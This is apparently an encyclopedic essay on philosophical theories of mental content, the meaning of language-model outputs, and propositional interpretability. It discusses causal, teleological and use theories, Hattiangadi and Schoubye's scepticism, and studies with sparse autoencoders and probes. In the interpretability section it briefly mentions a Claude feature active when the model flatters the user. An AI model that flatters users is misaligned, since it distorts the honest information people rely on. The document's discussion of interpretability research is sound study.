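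Fodor tried to solve the problem with causes alone. On his account, foxes cause Joan's state only because cats do. If cats didn't cause it, foxes wouldn't either, but cats would still cause it if foxes didn't. Fodor calls this *asymmetric dependence*. It makes cats the object of the state and *there is a cat* its content, so the state is a mistake when a fox causes it. The theory works less well for thoughts about things that can't cause them, such as tomorrow, a problem Ruth Millikan and others have pointed out in a similar theory.

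Millikan's own theory is *teleological*, meaning that it explains content through biological functions. She thinks of a representation as a message from a producer to a consumer, where natural selection or learning has shaped the two to work together. When a beaver splashes its tail, other beavers dive. We find the splash's content by looking at the past occasions when diving in response helped beavers survive. It helped on those occasions because there was danger. So the splash is about the beaver's surroundings at that moment, and its content is that there is danger there. A splash when there is no danger is false. Most splashes could even be false, as long as the true ones were frequent enough to benefit the beavers.

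This theory can also explain more complex contents. In a honey bee's dance, the direction and length of one run correspond to the direction and distance of nectar. A different run represents the nectar as elsewhere, so the dance has parts that vary independently, somewhat like the symbols on a map.

According to use theories, a state's content depends instead on what the state leads to. In David Papineau's version, a belief's content is roughly the condition that guarantees that acting on the belief will satisfy the believer's desires. If I want food and go to the fridge because of a belief, the belief's content is that there is food in the fridge, and the belief is false if the fridge is empty. Its object is whatever the content concerns, in this case the fridge. Papineau's condition needs some revision, because the success of my trip also depends on gravity and oxygen, which the belief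 is not about.

Other use theories focus on *inferential role*, the set of inferences a thinker makes to and from a state. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, says that use explains abstract concepts such as addition and democracy better than information does, but often doesn't settle exactly what a state represents. Inferential role theories also have trouble identifying errors. If I infer "that's a fish" from "that's a whale", we need some way to tell whether I am wrong about whales or just mean something different by "whale".

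### What the frog sees

Small, dark, moving things produce a visual state in frogs that makes them dart out their tongues. Suppose a child flicks a small black pellet past a frog, and the frog snaps at it. Has the frog made a mistake?

| Theory | Content of the frog's state | Is the frog mistaken about the pellet? |
|---|---|---|
| Informational (Dretske) | That there is food, or that there is something small, dark and moving, depending on how we describe the function | Unclear |
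| Causal (Fodor) | That there is something small, dark and moving | No |
| Teleological (Millikan) | That there is frog food | Yes |
| Use (Papineau) | That there is something that would satisfy the frog's need for food | Yes |

In the causal row, flies produce the state only because they are small, dark and moving. Pellets would still produce it if there were no flies. On an inferential-role theory, the state would have very little content, because the frog draws few inferences, if any.

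Even supporters of teleological theories disagree about the frog. Karen Neander argues that its eyes and brain have never been able to respond to nutritional value, so natural selection can't have favoured them for responding to it. On her view, the content is that there is something small, dark and moving, so the frog isn't wrong about the pellet. Frogs can still make mistakes, though. One with a damaged thalamus, for example, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own leg.

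Fodor raised this problem in 1990, and according to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, it has done much to convince philosophers that the whole project might fail. The distinction between content and object makes it a little less serious. The pellet caused the frog's state, and the frog is snapping at it. So we could say that the frog represents *of the pellet* that it is food, as Millikan's theory suggests, or that it is small, dark and moving, as Neander's does. Strictly, the content on Millikan's theory is just that there is frog food at that place and time, but she could add that the state is a response to the pellet. The two theories can then agree about the object and disagree only about the content.

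*Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* (Mann and Pain, 2022) describes a related objection from Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, that teleological theories explain a relation between a creature's states and the world but don't explain content. The objection relies on two standards for content: it must be capable of truth or falsity, and it must be intensional, so that replacing one description of a thing with another can make a difference. Mann and Pain answer that the objection works only if teleological theories have to meet both standards.

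Millikan's theory seems to meet the first, since a beaver's splash can be false. The second is harder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories of this kind are generally meant to explain reference and truth conditions rather than modes of presentation, so they won't explain how the Greeks could have two different thoughts about Venus. In the online discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan says that neither informational nor teleological theories pick out contents as definite as those we assume mental representations have.

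### A thermostat

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as it cools and switches on the furnace. McCarthy wrote that even a machine this simple can be said to have beliefs. Searle replies, without argument, that a theory on which thermostats have beliefs must be false. Chalmers suggests more modestly that a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70, even if these aren't beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense.

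Suppose the room is cold, but someone is holding a candle under the thermostat, so the furnace stays off. On Dretske's theory, the strip's function is to indicate the temperature of the room, so it is misrepresenting the room as warm. On Millikan's theory, the strip is the producer and the switch is the consumer, and the result is the same. But the thermostat has these functions only because people made it for a purpose. An explanation of original intentionality would be circular if it relied on functions that come from somebody's intentions. So on both theories, the thermostat's content and object are derived.

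On Fodor's theory, the strip represents its own temperature, because a cold room bends it only by cooling it. The strip is therefore not in error. A use theorist could say that the content concerns the room, because switching on the furnace keeps the room at 70 degrees only if the room is colder than that. The candle would then cause an error. But keeping the room at 70 degrees is the owner's goal. The thermostat makes no inferences, so it has no content on an inferential-role theory.

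Nicholas Shea's more recent teleological theory requires a system to produce its results in response to a range of inputs. Under this theory, a plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't represent anything, but one that also responds to light meets this requirement. A simple thermostat probably doesn't meet it.

### A trained network

Suppose engineers train a neural network to label photographs "cat" or "no cat". The network contains many adjustable numbers, called weights, which the training repeatedly changes to reduce errors. After training, one unit in the network is active for nearly all the pictures of cats. But almost all the cats in the training pictures were on sofas, and the unit is also active for a picture of an empty sofa.

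By Dretske's strict standard, the unit doesn't indicate a cat, because it can be active without one. We could require only a strong correlation during training, but then the unit carries information about both cats and sofas, and we need to use its function to decide which it represents. On Fodor's theory, we ask whether sofas activate the unit only because cats do. If the unit responds to the outline of a sofa, sofas would activate it even if cats didn't, so its content is that there is a sofa, and its response to the empty sofa is not an error.

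For Millikan, the consumer is the part of the network that uses the unit to produce the label. This part reduced errors during training when there was a cat in the picture, so the content is that there is a cat, and the unit misrepresents the empty sofa. Neander would again look at what the system can respond to, which would favour the sofa. The problem is the same as with the frog, with the cat in place of the food and the sofa in place of the black dot.

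Use theories favour the cat, because the unit makes the network produce the label "cat". Chalmers notes that researchers already test for this kind of use. If amplifying a unit's activity makes a system talk about cats or seek them out, that is some evidence that the unit represents cats. But our network only produces labels, so we can't tell from its behaviour whether the unit's content is that there is a cat or that people would label the picture "cat". A system that also chased cats or answered questions about them would give us more evidence.

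Millikan's answer assumes that training can play the role of natural selection. Neander's definition of functions in physiology rules this out because it refers to the reproductive success of an organism's ancestors. But most teleological theories also allow functions that come from learning, and Justin Garson argues that selection doesn't require reproduction. It can be enough that some items persist and others don't, as may happen with connections in a brain. Training a network modifies its weights rather than choosing between rival sets of them, so it doesn't fit even Garson's view perfectly. Still, the weights end up as they are because of how earlier changes affected the network's performance. If conditioning can give a state in a rat's brain a function, it is hard to see why training couldn't do the same for a state in a network.

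Although the engineers chose the task, they did not assign a job to this unit and may not know that it exists, so its function does not seem to be derived like the thermostat's. Dog breeders also select pointers for their own purposes, but when a pointer smells a partridge, its representation of the bird doesn't depend on a breeder's interpretation. So if Millikan is right about how states get their content, some trained networks probably have states with content of their own.

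This conclusion depends on the network's history. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce a second network with exactly the same weights. It would label every picture the same way, but its units would not have been selected for anything. For Millikan, they would have no content until the network had a history of its own. A use theorist who considers only present behaviour would treat the two networks alike.

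### Consciousness

Searle would say that all four theories leave out consciousness, which he thinks is the essential feature of minds. You believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris even while you are asleep, and this counts as a mental state because you can become conscious of it. The insulation around your nerve fibres helps you to think, but it isn't a mental state, because it could never be a conscious thought. On this view, a state can have original intentionality only if it is at least potentially conscious. Searle had held since the 1970s that only beings capable of consciousness can have intentional states, though he admitted he didn't know how to demonstrate it.

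Probably the best reason to agree with him is that the other theories have trouble with content. The Greeks had two thoughts about Venus because it appeared to them in two ways, and this seems to require someone to whom things can appear. The argument is much weaker for objects, because a state could be causally connected to Venus whether or not anyone was conscious of it.

The view also seems to conflict with how scientists explain vision. They say that certain neurons in the visual system represent edges, but nobody can become conscious of what a single neuron is doing. Searle would have to say that these neurons have only as-if intentionality, like the thirsty lawn. But the explanations seem to work, and they rely on the idea that such a neuron can misrepresent an edge. One response is to let scientists use "represent" for states that carry information and guide behaviour, and to reserve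 "belief" for conscious beings. Chalmers does something similar when he speaks of a system's models and goals to avoid the debate about whether it has a mind.

If Searle is right, a network that can't be conscious has no thoughts about cats, however well we train it. Its sentences would still have derived content and derived objects, and they could be true or false, like the sign by the bridge. We would have to know whether a network could be conscious to find out whether it had original intentionality, and there is no agreed test for that. Even a conscious machine might lack original intentionality, because its only conscious states might be like the driver's undirected anxiety, with no thoughts about the world.

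## What the outputs of language models say and refer to

The sign by the bridge has derived content because someone put it there to tell drivers something. A language model's sentence may lack even derived content. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a chatbot's output looks like English but has no content, and that the names in it don't refer to anything.

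Suppose a driver asks a chatbot about her route and it prints "The bridge is closed." We might claim that this sentence has a meaning, that the chatbot says something by it, or that the chatbot asserts it (puts it forward as true). The first claim can be true without the second, and the second without the third. A photocopier that copies a sign reading "The bridge is closed" produces a meaningful sentence but says nothing by it. Someone who says "Suppose the bridge is closed" says something by the last four words but does not assert them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny all three claims about chatbots, while most of their opponents defend only the claim about the sentence.

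### Bats, glasses and boots

The argument is short:

1. An expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models have no such intentions or attitudes.
3. So their outputs have no meaning.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita looks up and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She believes it is the flying mammal, but it is a piece of sports equipment. Everyone else can see this, so they naturally take her to be talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most of us to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, "bat" meant the animal because she intended it to, even though her audience reasonably interpreted it the other way.

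Pronouns raise the same problem, as in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." The most natural reading is that Maya was wearing her own glasses. But if we know that Sita can see things at a distance only with her red glasses on, we will probably think that Sita was wearing them. Either woman could also have been wearing the other's glasses. A speaker's intention settles which of these four readings she means, but according to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, nothing settles it when a model produces the same words.

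Hattiangadi and Schoubye's more general argument uses the sentence "There is something in the boot." A boot is footwear in Canada, but in Britain it can also be the luggage space of a car, so Sita's intention determines which variety of English she is speaking. Among Canadians in Toronto, though, she can't use the sentence to talk about a car, because she has no reason to think they would understand her. Marks and sounds mean nothing by themselves, and the same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages. They conclude that even an unambiguous word has its English meaning only if the person using it has somehow latched on to the conventions of English.

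They don't think speakers have to reflect on conventions. Small children can speak without the concept of a convention. An intention can be *implicit*, which for Sita means that her thought about the animal leads her to say "bat".

### Does a sentence need an intention behind it?

The sentence about the glasses is unclear, but all four readings are false if neither woman was wearing red glasses. Since the sentence still rules something out, it does not show that a model's output is meaningless.

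Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that these are only its readings *in English*, and that nothing makes the model's output English. Their case then depends entirely on the argument about boots. But suppose a motorist in Leeds asks a chatbot where his spare wheel is, and it prints "In the boot." It is hard to believe that the word might just as well mean footwear. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow in passing that a model's use of "tall" might rely on the user's prompt, which could make clear whether someone is being compared with adults or with five-year-olds. If a prompt can clarify "tall", it can probably also clarify "boot" and "bat", and chatbots nearly always respond to a prompt.

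Sita's mistake about the bat shows at most that a speaker's intention wins when it conflicts with the surroundings. The surroundings could still settle the matter when there is no intention. Similarly, a will overrides the ordinary rules of inheritance, but those rules still determine who gets the house when someone dies without a will.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, makes a related point, taken from the philosopher Emma Borg, that intentions may have been needed to set up a linguistic convention without being needed every time someone follows it. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, also reject the first premise. They hold that an ordinary theory of human language already covers chatbots, because people also sometimes produce words that differ from what they have in mind. For example, a passenger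 giving directions may say "left" when she means "right". Her word still means left, which is why the driver can complain afterwards.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the passenger at least intended to speak English. That is a much weaker requirement than their original one, which called for an intention about each word. Grindrod concedes that some words remain difficult to explain without intentions. What "that" refers to often depends on pointing, tone of voice or what people can see around them, and a model has little or no access to these. So an output containing "that" may sometimes have no definite object, even if the rest of it is ordinary English.

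### Does a model lack the intentions?

A language model breaks text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a *vector*, a list of numbers. It uses these vectors to calculate how likely each possible token is to come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that no part of this process is an intention, even an implicit one.

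One of their reasons is that "bat" has the same vector whether the text is about animals or cricket, so the vector can't determine which is meant. But the vector is the same only at the start. As Grindrod explains, a *transformer*, the design behind current models, repeatedly replaces each word's vector with a weighted sum of the vectors for the words around it. The vector for "bat" can therefore become quite different in a text about caves and a text about cricket. This removes one reason for thinking that the model couldn't have an intention, though it doesn't give the model one.

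They also point out that a transformer can work on proteins or brain scans as well as on text, and argue that it has no way of knowing that its vectors stand for language. But the impulses that travel from Sita's ears to her brain aren't labeled "English" either. If she can still have thoughts about bats, the lack of a label can't be what prevents a model from having them.

Another argument is that training teaches models only to predict tokens, so if a model intends anything, it intends to predict the next one. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against confusing this early stage of training with the finished product. Developers usually then train the same weights on people's judgments about which answers are better, so the training no longer consists only of predicting what comes next in a text. But a model that produces the sort of answer people prefer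 need not intend to tell them anything.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's best evidence that no thought lies behind a model's answers is randomness. Developers usually make a model choose its next token partly at random, so it may give inconsistent answers to the same question on different occasions, and no single thought could explain them all. Sita may choose between several ways of telling a tourist which train to take, but they all express the same thought. Inconsistency is a good reason to doubt that a thought lies behind a model's answers, but there is no such reason when only the wording varies and the answer is always the F train.

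On their own account, an implicit intention is a connection between an internal representation and behaviour. So whether a model has one depends on whether something inside it represents, say, the F train and helps produce the answer. We can't learn this from a description of tokens and probabilities, just as we couldn't learn whether Sita has such an intention from a description of her nerve cells.

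Some philosophers think that models have a weak kind of communicative intention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Attah defends this view by explaining such intentions as "degrees of freedom within a system of choices", and that Montemayor argues GPT-3 had none because it had no goals in communicating. Freire and colleagues doubt that having many possible outputs is enough. They are right to doubt it, because a slot machine also has many possible outputs but no communicative intentions. The second premise may still be true, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye have not established it.

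### Meaning by pretence

If a chatbot's outputs are meaningless, we need to explain why people learn things from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that readers supply the meaning. If ants happened to trace an English sentence in the sand, we would automatically read it as English, although we would admit that the ants hadn't said anything. In reading it, we pretend that a competent speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result *ersatz* meaning.

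Suppose we ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it replies, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." We take "bat" to mean the animal because this makes the answer relevant and more likely to teach us something. If we took it to mean sports equipment, the sentence would be obviously false. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye say this reading would not, strictly speaking, be a misunderstanding, because there is nothing to misunderstand.

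This is hard to accept, because a child who read the answer and concluded that cricket bats are mammals would have misread the sentence, not just chosen an unhelpful pretence.

Pretence also doesn't fully explain how we learn from chatbots. It explains how a reader gets from the marks to a thought about bats, but not why that thought is so often true. Nobody could learn much zoology by reading ant trails as English. Chatbot output is more accurate because people who knew about bats wrote the text the chatbot learned from. It is then natural to add that the output also owes its meaning to those people.

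### Names and the history of their use

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a different argument for scepticism. They treat meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, and argue that a system can't learn this relation from the form of words alone. In their thought experiment, which Freire and colleagues retell, two stranded people exchange messages while a hyper-intelligent octopus listens in. The octopus learns to predict the messages so well that it can impersonate one of the people, but it fails when a good answer depends on circumstances it can't observe.

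This shows how little the octopus knows, but its words might still refer. Suppose one of the islanders asks about their boat, and the octopus replies, "The boat is still on the beach." The octopus has never seen a boat and can't check, but if the boat has drifted away, the islander has received a false message about that boat. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, distinguish their question of whether a model's words *have* a relation to the world from Bender and Koller's question of whether a model can *learn* that relation.

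They argue that language models' words might refer to things, on the kind of causal account that Kripke and Putnam proposed. In their example, everything Luke knows about the mathematician Peano comes from one sentence, which says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts this to a friend. The sentence is false, because Gödel proved the result, but it is still about Peano. As in Kripke's example of Feynman, the name refers to Peano because Luke got it from a community that uses it for Peano, regardless of what Luke knows about him.

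Suppose a model learns from the same sentence and prints it. The text it learned from has the same history as the text Luke read, so if the model belongs to the community in the relevant sense, its "Peano" refers to Peano too. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that it belongs, but they think the way chatbots converse is some evidence that it does.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a history is not enough, because whoever uses a name must also intend to preserve its reference. They quote Kripke, who says that if he hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, he is no longer using it for the French emperor. This example shows that someone can break the chain by deciding to use a name for something else, but not that the chain breaks when nobody makes such a decision. Without one, the name may keep its old reference by default.

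Mandelkern and Linzen allow that some "lightweight" intention to use words as the community does might be necessary, but warn against demanding more of models than of children. They also describe Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen that sends and receives text. He learns to use it well, and most of us would say that he can refer to Peano. The example is a good reply to the claim that isolation from the world makes reference impossible. It doesn't answer Hattiangadi and Schoubye, though, because Izzy is human and we naturally assume that he has intentions.

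The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further in their 2021 book, *Making AI Intelligible*. They think existing theories of reference are biased toward human beings, and they want to remove any requirement that a system have attitudes in order to refer. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Cappelen and Dever propose that a system can refer to the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training. If most of the information a model associates with "Peano" comes from Peano, the model refers to Peano when it uses the name, even if much of that information is false.

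Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. On Cappelen and Dever's proposal, if a famous boxer is the dominant source of what a model associates with the name, then a bank's chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer. The objection rests partly on the claim that the model has only one vector for the name, which we have seen is true only at the start of processing. But the proposal still needs changing. The customer may not appear in the training data, and his details reach the model only during the conversation, so Cappelen and Dever would have to count that information too.

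### Sentences with a function

Grindrod thinks philosophers have been applying the wrong theories to language models. Theories of mental content explain what gives a *thought* its content, and he doubts that a model trained to predict words satisfies them. But a model's outputs are sentences, and a *sentence* can rely for its content on a language that already exists.

Grindrod therefore turns to Millikan's theory, which explains content by biological functions, and uses the part about linguistic forms. On this theory, people keep using the declarative form because it often gives hearers true beliefs, which benefits both speaker and hearer. Producing true beliefs is the form's function, and it can do this because declarative sentences correspond to possible states of affairs. "The bridge is closed" is therefore true if the bridge is closed, whatever the speaker is thinking. The sentence must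 belong to a lineage of reproduced sentences, and its function must help explain why someone or something reproduced it. An ant's trail doesn't meet these conditions because any resemblance to a sentence is a coincidence. Grindrod argues that a model's output does, because training has made the model sensitive to the circumstances in which people use each word, and these depend on what the word is for.

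He gives a similar account of names, based on the work of the philosopher Gareth Evans. Each name has a *naming practice*, a body of information that a community associates with the bearer. *Producers* know the bearer and can add to the information. *Consumers* only draw on it, as we all do when we talk about Aristotle. Language models are only consumers, so they depend on people who have dealt with the bearers. This account accepts part of the sceptics' case but still treats the model's words as meaningful. Evans thought that a speaker must intend to join a particular practice, mainly because several people can share a name, and Grindrod has to drop this requirement.

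Freire and colleagues object that even if Millikan's theory applies to models, it does not show whether they do anything intentionally, so it can't justify attributing mental properties to them. Grindrod relies on a correspondence between the sentence and the world, though they describe it as one between a model's internal states and the world. He explicitly sets aside what is in the speaker's mind, so he can accept their conclusion. Their objection works only against someone who infers that a chatbot has thoughts because its sentences are meaningful.

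### Libraries and photocopiers

Anyone who thinks that models have no attitudes but produce meaningful outputs has to explain where the meaning comes from. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues compare models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view *bibliotechnism* and ask how much it can explain.

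If text can inherit its meaning from earlier text, exact copies are easy to explain. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a broken photocopier, the copies are still about Shakespeare, although nobody meant to make them. But language models mostly produce new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald begin with a simple program that takes a sentence and replaces any name in it with another. Given a sentence about Shakespeare's birth, it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564." Even if nobody has ever thought this, the sentence is meaningful and false. The name gets its meaning from earlier uses, and the structure comes from the original sentence.

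A program that picks single words at random can print a sentence only by luck, so Lederman and Mahowald count only the individual words as meaningful. But modern models reliably turn intelligible text into new intelligible text, and would presumably print gibberish if they had been trained on gibberish. So their new sentences can inherit meaning too.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that models are sensitive only to statistical patterns that go with intelligibility, not to intelligibility itself. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights.

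This is less damaging than it looks, because what people write depends on what their words mean. If "cat" meant dog, many more sentences would describe "cats" barking. To keep the patterns the same, we would have to change the world along with the language. Twin Earth is such a case, since its texts about "water" match ours but concern a different substance, XYZ. A model trained there might well have the same weights as one trained here. But a person on Twin Earth may also be the same inside as a person on Earth, and we don't conclude that their words refer to nothing.

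### A name that nobody had used

Lederman and Mahowald then present a case that the library comparison can't easily explain. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a historical person and give true facts about them under an invented name, without revealing who it was. ChatGPT wrote that "Marion Starlight" was born in the 18th century and wrote a famous pamphlet criticizing the French monarchy and defending the third estate (the commoners). It said that Starlight became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the Reign of Terror, and was arrested and executed in the Thermidorian Reaction of 1794.

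Lederman and Mahowald think the name "Marion Starlight" plausibly refers to Robespierre. If so, the sentence "Marion Starlight was executed" has the ordinary content that a certain person was executed, and it is about Robespierre. The words "was executed" can get their meaning from earlier texts, but the name can't get its reference from them, because presumably nobody had ever called Robespierre "Marion Starlight".

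They look for human intentions that might supply the reference:

- *People who gave feedback in training.* Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without this training could do the task well enough too.
- *The model's makers.* A precise thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, thanks to what its makers intended. But two teams might build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other just to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first team's model produced meaningful text.
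- *The user.* Perhaps the user intends the name to refer to whoever the text describes. But if a random process had happened to produce the same prompt, Lederman and Mahowald think the name would still refer to Robespierre.
- *The reader.* Cappelen and Dever suggest that an output's meaning can depend on how readers would understand it. Lederman and Mahowald think this is the most promising reply, but it has to explain why a sentence that the wind happens to write in the sand is meaningless, since readers would understand that equally well.

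The reply about the user is better than they allow. It may be right about ordinary conversations even if it doesn't cover a prompt that nobody wrote. But it is hard to say what the user intends. He doesn't know who Marion Starlight is, so he can't intend the name to refer to Robespierre. He may intend it to refer to whoever fits the description, or to whoever the model has picked.

The description doesn't fit Robespierre especially well. Saint-Just and Couthon also served on the Committee of Public Safety and went to the guillotine with him. Sieyès, who survived the Revolution, wrote the most famous pamphlet on behalf of the third estate. If the remark about the pamphlet is a mistake, we would like to call it a mistake *about Robespierre*, as Luke's message is a mistake about Peano. But unlike Luke's word, which has a history that leads back to Peano, "Marion Starlight" has no history. So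 if neither the description nor the history of the name makes Robespierre the object, the model must in some sense have picked him.

The model may not have picked anyone, since a model can write a description that fits several people and settle on one of them only when someone asks. We could test this by stopping the model after each sentence and asking it many times, from the same point, who Marion Starlight is. If the answers were split between Robespierre and Saint-Just, the name probably had no definite object up to then. If the answer was Robespierre from the first vague sentence onwards, that would be some evidence that he was the object all along. Many newer chatbots also write working notes before they answer, and a note such as "I'll use Marion Starlight for Robespierre" would introduce the name explicitly.

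In Lederman and Mahowald's other example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of it and uses the names to describe it. They consider this a stronger case because both the picture and the names are new. They expected models to succeed but did not test how reliably models do. In one way, though, this example is easier for the library view to explain. If the model prints "Call the taller tower Bim", the conventions of English and the picture determine what "Bim" refers to, so the sentence can inherit its meaning in the way Lederman and Mahowald have already described. The name "Marion Starlight" is harder to explain because the task forbids the model to tell the user whom the name refers to.

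Lederman and Mahowald suggest the simpler explanation that the model *intends* the name for Robespierre. According to *interpretationism*, which is close to Dennett's view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. So anyone who gives this theory some credence should treat successful new names as some evidence that models have intentions. If models do have intentions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise is false. But the strength of the evidence depends on whether attributing the intention leads to correct predictions. If the model would have named Saint-Just half the time, then saying it intended Robespierre all along is a poor explanation of what it wrote.

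### Saying and asserting

"ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" is a 'that' report with a program as its subject. Freire and colleagues warn that the verb encourages us to think of the program as an intentional speaker. But "says" doesn't require an intentional speaker, since we also report that a sign says that the bridge is closed. Here "says" attributes content only to the words, whereas "ChatGPT insists that Paris is the capital" also attributes an attitude to the program.

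Mandelkern and Linzen, and also Lederman and Mahowald, distinguish a word's referring to something from a speaker's referring to it. A speaker says something with a sentence when she uses it to get something across, and this does seem to require an intention. So Hattiangadi and Schoubye's first premise is much more plausible about *saying* than about the meaning of a sentence. If we ask a chatbot whether by "bat" it meant the animal or the sports equipment, it will usually tell us. We would expect this of a speaker, but also of a program that had learned from millions of conversations.

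On a common view, asserting something involves taking responsibility for its truth. If a road sign is wrong, drivers blame the highway authority, which made the assertion by putting up the sign. Similarly, a railway company that uses a chatbot to answer questions about tickets may be making assertions through it, even in sentences that none of its staff has read. If so, a passenger who bought the wrong ticket because of the chatbot's answer could hold the company responsible, even if the chatbot itself had asserted nothing.

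When a general-purpose chatbot produces a sentence, there may be nobody who vouches for it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that if a chatbot's outputs are not assertions, they are not testimony either, so we can't learn things from them by taking someone's word. We could still learn from them the way we learn the temperature from a thermometer, but the driver who reads "The bridge is closed" would then need some reason to think that the chatbot is usually right about bridges.

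## Whether internal states carry propositions

A chatbot's sentence "The bridge is closed" has a meaning in English, whatever goes on inside the machine. To find out whether the network itself represents that the bridge is closed, we have to look at its *activations*, the numbers its units produce as it processes a text. Researchers have found many activation patterns that correspond to particular concepts, but Chalmers argues that finding concepts isn't enough to show which proposition the network represents. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the network could be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*.

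"Feed the humans, don't kill them" and "Kill the humans, don't feed them" use the same concepts and differ only in how they combine them. A list of concepts could not tell them apart, even if it included negation. Chalmers therefore distinguishes *conceptual interpretability*, which aims to find the concepts a system uses, from *propositional interpretability*, which aims to find the propositions it represents and its attitudes to them.

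His long-term goal is a *thought log*, a list of a system's attitudes that another program would compile from a full description of the system. His own sample concerns a game of chess. For a system that drives a car, part of the log might read:

Goal: I reach the station by noon.

Judgment (credence 0.9): The bridge is closed.

Goal: I take the ferry.

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Each line of the log gives an attitude and a content, like Searle's formula S(r). A complete log would never end, because a system that believes that the bridge is closed arguably also believes that the bridge is closed or the moon is made of cheese, and so on for every other claim that "or" could add. Chalmers suggests that a log could include only the states that are active at the time. In a network, active states are in the activations, while inactive beliefs would be in the weights.

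The project resembles one from 1974, when David Lewis asked how we could work out the beliefs and desires of a man called Karl if we knew all the physical facts about him. Nobody has ever known that much about a person. We can read every number in a network, but we still need a way to get from those numbers to propositions.

### Information, use and error

A pattern of activations can correlate with something without representing it. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three tests for representation, which draw on the informational and use theories of content. We can apply them to BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. In "The man with the children ___ at us", BERT gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave", and we suspect that some pattern of activations inside it represents "man" as singular.

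- *Information.* We collect BERT's activations for many sentences and train a *probe*, a small classifier, to tell from them whether a noun is singular. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the pattern carries this information.
- *Use.* We alter the activations so that the probe becomes less certain, and change as little else as possible. If BERT then gets worse at choosing the verb, it was using the information.
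- *Misrepresentation.* It must be possible for the pattern to be wrong, for example by presenting "man" as plural.

Testing whether a network uses the information in an internal state is hard because nobody knows how the later layers read the earlier ones. Harding treats successful probes as stand-ins for the later layers, and requires an alteration to the state to work against every plausible probe.

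The test of misrepresentation is more controversial. Harding wants misrepresentation to explain a network's failures, just as correct representation explains its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops this test on the grounds that neither correct representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. That seems right, since a driver who correctly believes that the bridge is closed may still drive up to it out of habit. But we still need the test here, because a pattern that could never be wrong would not carry a proposition.

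A pattern that passes all three tests may still carry only a very simple proposition. BERT's pattern would represent that *this noun is singular*, with the pattern supplying the property and its position in the sentence identifying the noun. To represent that Greg lives in Italy, a network also has to connect Greg and Italy in the right way.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known search for concepts is a 2024 study of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Chalmers, Templeton and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network with two layers. For each token, Claude's middle layer produces a vector of perhaps 10,000 numbers. The autoencoder turns this vector into a list of 34 million numbers, of which only about a hundred are nonzero, and then uses the list to approximate the original vector. Because so few numbers can be active at once, many of them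 come to correspond to a single recognizable subject. Researchers call the numbers in this list *features*. Just under half of the features seemed interpretable, although the researchers used Claude itself to interpret them.

One feature in Claude is active when a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge or a picture shows it. When the researchers amplified this feature, Claude began to talk obsessively about the bridge. So the feature carries information about the bridge, and Claude uses that information.

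It is harder to say whether the feature can be wrong. Other bridges sometimes activate it. If its content were that the Golden Gate Bridge is present, this would be an error, like the cat unit's response to an empty sofa. But the feature responds to mentions of the bridge, so it is presumably also active for "The Golden Gate Bridge is not in Rome" and "Imagine that nobody had built the Golden Gate Bridge". The feature seems to work like a name, which can occur in true sentences, false sentences and suppositions, so it is good evidence of a concept but not of a proposition.

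Other features are harder to classify. One is active when code is unsafe, and its content might be that *this code is unsafe*. Another is active when Claude flatters the user, but a person can flatter someone without thinking about flattery, so this feature may not be a concept at all. Even if a few features carry whole propositions, Claude can handle far more propositions than it could have features for, so it would have to build most of them from concepts.

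### Boards, beakers and boxes

The board game Othello provides a clearer test for propositions. Each of its 64 squares is empty or holds a black or white tile. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the game, then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activations. The probes could detect a black tile on the square e4. When they changed the activations from the pattern for a black tile on e4 to the pattern for a white one, the network made moves that better suited a white tile there.

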